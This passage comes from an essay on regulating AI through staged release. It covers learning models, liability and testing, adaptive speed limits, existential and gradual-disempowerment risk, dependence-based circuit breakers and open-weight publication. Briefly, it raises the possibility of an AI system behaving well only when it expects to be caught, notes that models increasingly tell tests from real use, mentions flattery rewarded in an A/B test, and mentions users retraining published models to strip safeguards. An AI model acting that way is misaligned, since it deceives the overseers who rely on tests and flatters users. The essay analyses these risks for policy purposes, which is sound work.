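The answer changes if use cannot be stopped once it has begun. At an 8 per cent chance of harm, a regulator who cannot learn should allow full use, but one who can should start at about 64 per cent. At 11 per cent, a regulator who cannot learn should allow nothing, while one who can should start at about 45 per cent. The prospect of learning therefore makes optimists more careful and pessimists bolder. (These figures follow from Gans's formulas for expected value, because the solutions printed in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

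Gans compared the two assumptions about learning in a single model. The table shows how being able to learn affects the best size of the first stage.

| | Use can be stopped | Use cannot be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only through use | larger | smaller for optimists, larger or unchanged for pessimists |
| Harm appears with time alone | unchanged | smaller for optimists, unchanged for pessimists |

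Gans differs from Acemoglu and Lensman mainly on whether people must use a technology to discover its harms, and secondarily on whether they can stop using it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. This is plausible, because all three depend on habits that people have yet to form. But the argument for going straight to full use holds only if learning also requires wide use. In the worked example, where 20 per cent use is enough to reveal everything, a larger first stage only adds damage.

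Gans's model also assumes that a sign of harm reaches someone who will act on it. Robodebt harmed people for years while the department measured savings, and flattery counted as an improvement in OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025. The chance of discovering a harm depends on monitoring as well as use. If monitoring in the worked example were half as good, revealing the harm for certain would take 40 per cent of full use, and the best result would fall from 6 to 4.

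Similar reasoning applies to pauses. Acemoglu signed the March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to a guest article in Business & Finance. Such a pause is useful only if people learn something during it. The letter asked companies to spend the time developing shared safety rules, which they can do without releasing anything. But waiting six months would reveal little about how a new system changes schools.

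Gans also recommends funding research into rival designs, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. Nuclear power is a cautionary example, because military needs shaped the early choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. Funding rival designs would help with Collingridge's dilemma, since withdrawing a technology is easier when an alternative already exists.

### Who should control the test

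A company may prefer a larger first stage than society would, because other people bear most of the damage. Economists usually suggest making the company pay for the harm. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) found that this works if the company can pay for all of it. But a company can lose only what it owns, so very large damages do not deter it fully. The paper also found that requiring official approval before release was not enough, because companies still had reason to develop overly risky designs. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close to the best result.

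In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the same economists, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, now recommend a different policy. The regulator would require a test on a limited number of users and then either approve wider release or order withdrawal. Their new model allows for honest disagreement. A developer that sincerely believes its product is harmless expects to pay no damages, so liability does not slow it down. A tax on expected harm would have to account for the developer's beliefs, which the regulator cannot observe, and the developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic. A limit on the number of users works whatever the developer believes.

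The two recommendations differ partly because the developer in the newer model has already designed its product, so it cannot respond to the rules by choosing a riskier design. Companies in the earlier model could, which made approval inadequate. Real companies both disagree with regulators and choose what to build, so there is a good case for keeping some liability alongside the test.

In the 2026 model, the first few users are the most informative. If a test must cover 20 per cent of the population to be certain of revealing something, a test on 5 per cent might have a 50 per cent chance of doing so, compared with 25 per cent in the worked example. Some testing is therefore always worthwhile when full release looks too risky, although the model ignores the fixed cost of running a test. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026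 as a real case of a company limiting use to learn about risks.

If release is irreversible, their rule becomes a choice between permitting and forbidding it. They reach this result by giving the second period no weight, which also removes any benefit from widening a small release later. The result is too strong, because a small first stage can be worthwhile even if it cannot be undone. In the worked example, if the 20 per cent of use in the first stage had to continue even after the harm became known, the value of that stage would fall from 6 to 2.4. This is still better than releasing everything or nothing.

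In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from a technology's spread with learning from the passage of time. A side effect may need both before it is visible. In their model, the technology cannot be scaled back once it has spread. At each date, the regulator caps the spread at the level it would choose given what it knows by then, and the company may go more slowly without penalty. They call this an "adaptive speed limit".

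The paper proves that no other scheme of charges or limits guarantees a better result than this limit when the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how much it cares about the harm. In the model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is never more cautious than society. So when the company chooses to stay below the limit, it has a reason that society would share, and the regulator can leave it alone. The limit is also the only such scheme that the regulator would never have grounds to replace later.

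The proof does not protect the limit from lobbying, and it applies only if the regulator knows how harm comes to light. Suppose the regulator in the worked example believes that 20 per cent of full use is enough to reveal the harm, but the true figure is 60. A first stage at 20 per cent then has only a one in three chance of revealing a harm, and a regulator who trusts a clean result and allows full release can expect a loss of 6 instead of a gain of 6.

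### When nobody survives the first mistake

A small first stage is useful because it does little damage, but some dangers may do just as much damage in a small release as in a large one. If the harmful technology in the worked example did its full damage of 100 as soon as anyone used it, a 20 per cent first stage would be worth −10, and the regulator would do better never to release the technology.

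In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case. He calls a risk existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects. He noted that people learned to manage plagues and other disasters by trial and error, and that humanity as a whole survived them all. Nobody can learn that way from a disaster that leaves no survivors, so Bostrom concluded that ordinary risk management is ineffective against existential risks.

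*H* in the timing condition is then close to zero, so no breaker is fast enough. The only remaining option is an interlock, but when the technology is new, perhaps nobody knows which dangerous state the interlock should prevent.

A common reply is that smaller accidents will come first and give people time to act. Suppose serious but survivable accidents happen ten times as often as fatal ones, at random and independently. The chance that the first accident is survivable is then 10/11, or 91 per cent. If people act only after the third warning, the first three accidents must all be survivable, and the chance of that is (10/11)³, or 75 per cent. The reply is therefore much stronger if people act on the first warning than if they need several.

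The record of responding to warnings is poor. The Therac-25 gave several patients overdoses before the authorities had clinics stop using it routinely, and OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026 after warnings in May and June. But the attack on Hugging Face led to pauses and repairs, so it served as a warning for at least one kind of danger.

Small accidents may also stop being a useful warning of large ones. If engineers fix each small fault without finding the common cause, small accidents become rarer while a large one stays as likely as before. An AI system that behaved well whenever it expected to be caught would also produce few small accidents. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use. This gives the worry some support, but it is not evidence that any model is behaving well only until it can misbehave undetected.

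*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the critical book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's definition of existential risk sets the bar far too high, because it puts violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category if humanity survives it. This is a fair complaint about priorities. Survivable catastrophes are terrible in themselves, and the reply to Bostrom also depends on them as warnings.

Deciding which technologies to withhold requires knowing how likely each one is to destroy humanity, which Bostrom's argument does not establish. Acemoglu and Lensman describe a model by the economist Charles Jones in which AI speeds up growth but has a small chance of killing everyone. Whether people should use it depends largely on how quickly extra income loses its value to them as they get richer. If it loses value quickly, faster growth is unlikely to be worth the risk to everyone's life.

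### Harm that builds up without an event

The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that this leaves out another way disaster could happen. Smaller harms from AI, which people usually treat as ethical or social problems, could accumulate until they pass a critical threshold.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have fewer ways to make them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each replacement may look sensible to the organisation that makes it, and organisations that refuse may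 lose to competitors.

Both arguments are open to the objection that societies correct themselves. Each harm gives people a reason to respond, as they did to car exhausts and unsafe drugs, so harms do not simply add up. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore holds only if some harms weaken that response, for example by making people distrust the news that would alert them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of feedback more directly. In their account, people who lose economic power also find it harder to defend their political power.

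A second objection is that AI systems that reliably followed their users' wishes could help people notice and resist the drift. That would help individuals but would not remove the competition between organisations. For example, a company's AI system could follow its managers' wishes perfectly while the managers replaced their staff. We cannot tell from either argument how likely the outcome is, and there is no past case to measure.

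It is hard to design a circuit breaker for gradual harm because no single event would trip it. A breaker that compares each year with the last would also miss a slow decline. If, for example, the share of a hospital's staff who can work safely without its software fell by 3 per cent a year, it would be 46 per cent lower after 20 years. A breaker set to trip when the share is 20 per cent below its starting level would trip in the eighth year.

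The example measures dependence instead of harm, which is probably the better choice here. By the time the harm was obvious, withdrawal could be too difficult. Several signs of dependence are measurable:

- how long an organisation takes to restore basic services when it switches the system off in a drill;
- how often people who review the system's decisions overrule it, including cases where the reviewers know that an error has been planted;
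- what share of national income goes to wages, and what share of tax revenue comes from them.

The drill is the most practical because one organisation can run it and act on the result. For instance, if a ward took more than four hours to return to working safely, the hospital would have to retrain staff before it gave the software any more tasks. This breaker stops expansion but leaves existing use alone, so a false trip does little damage. It resembles Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit.

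National figures are much weaker triggers. The share of income that goes to wages can fall because of trade or tax changes, so a breaker based on it would often trip for the wrong reason. It is also unclear what the breaker would stop, since thousands of organisations would each be responsible for a small part of the fall. Such figures are better suited to starting a public inquiry than to triggering an automatic halt. The inquiry would need a deadline and someone with a duty to respond, or its findings could be ignored, as warnings about Robodebt were.

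### Model weights that nobody can recall

Publishing an AI model's weights makes the release itself irreversible, because anyone can copy the files and run the model on their own computers. The developer can remove its own copy, but it cannot delete the others, block an abusive user or install a better filter. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. In the timing condition, *S* is infinite, so faster detection does not help the developer stop the harm.

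Some of the benefits of publishing a model come from the same lack of control. When the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5, every user lost access, but people running a published model on their own machines would have kept access. Researchers can examine a published model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments on the same version. A hospital can use one without sending patients' records to an outside company. Publication also makes it harder for a few companies or governments to control who may use AI.

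Supporters of publication add that the relevant risk is the increase over what people can already do with other models and tools. This is the right comparison for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if a freely available one already gives the same help with cyberattacks. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any release looking dangerous. A fixed limit on abilities would avoid that, for the same reason as the hospital's fixed starting level.

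Developers can still stage an irreversible release by starting with access they can withdraw. A company could offer a model through its own servers for a year, monitor its use, and publish the weights only if no serious harm appears. The delay would also give defenders time to repair software flaws that the model can find. Researchers would have to wait for full access, but the company could let some of them examine the weights earlier under supervision.

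The hosted stage cannot reveal every harm, because some people will misuse a model only when nobody is watching and they can remove its safeguards. In the worked example, a hosted stage at 20 per cent of full use costs 2, and publishing afterwards is better than never releasing the model only if the stage has more than a two in three chance of revealing a harm. Monitoring ordinary users may fall well short of that, so the company should also pay test teams to retrain the model and attack it as outsiders would after publication.
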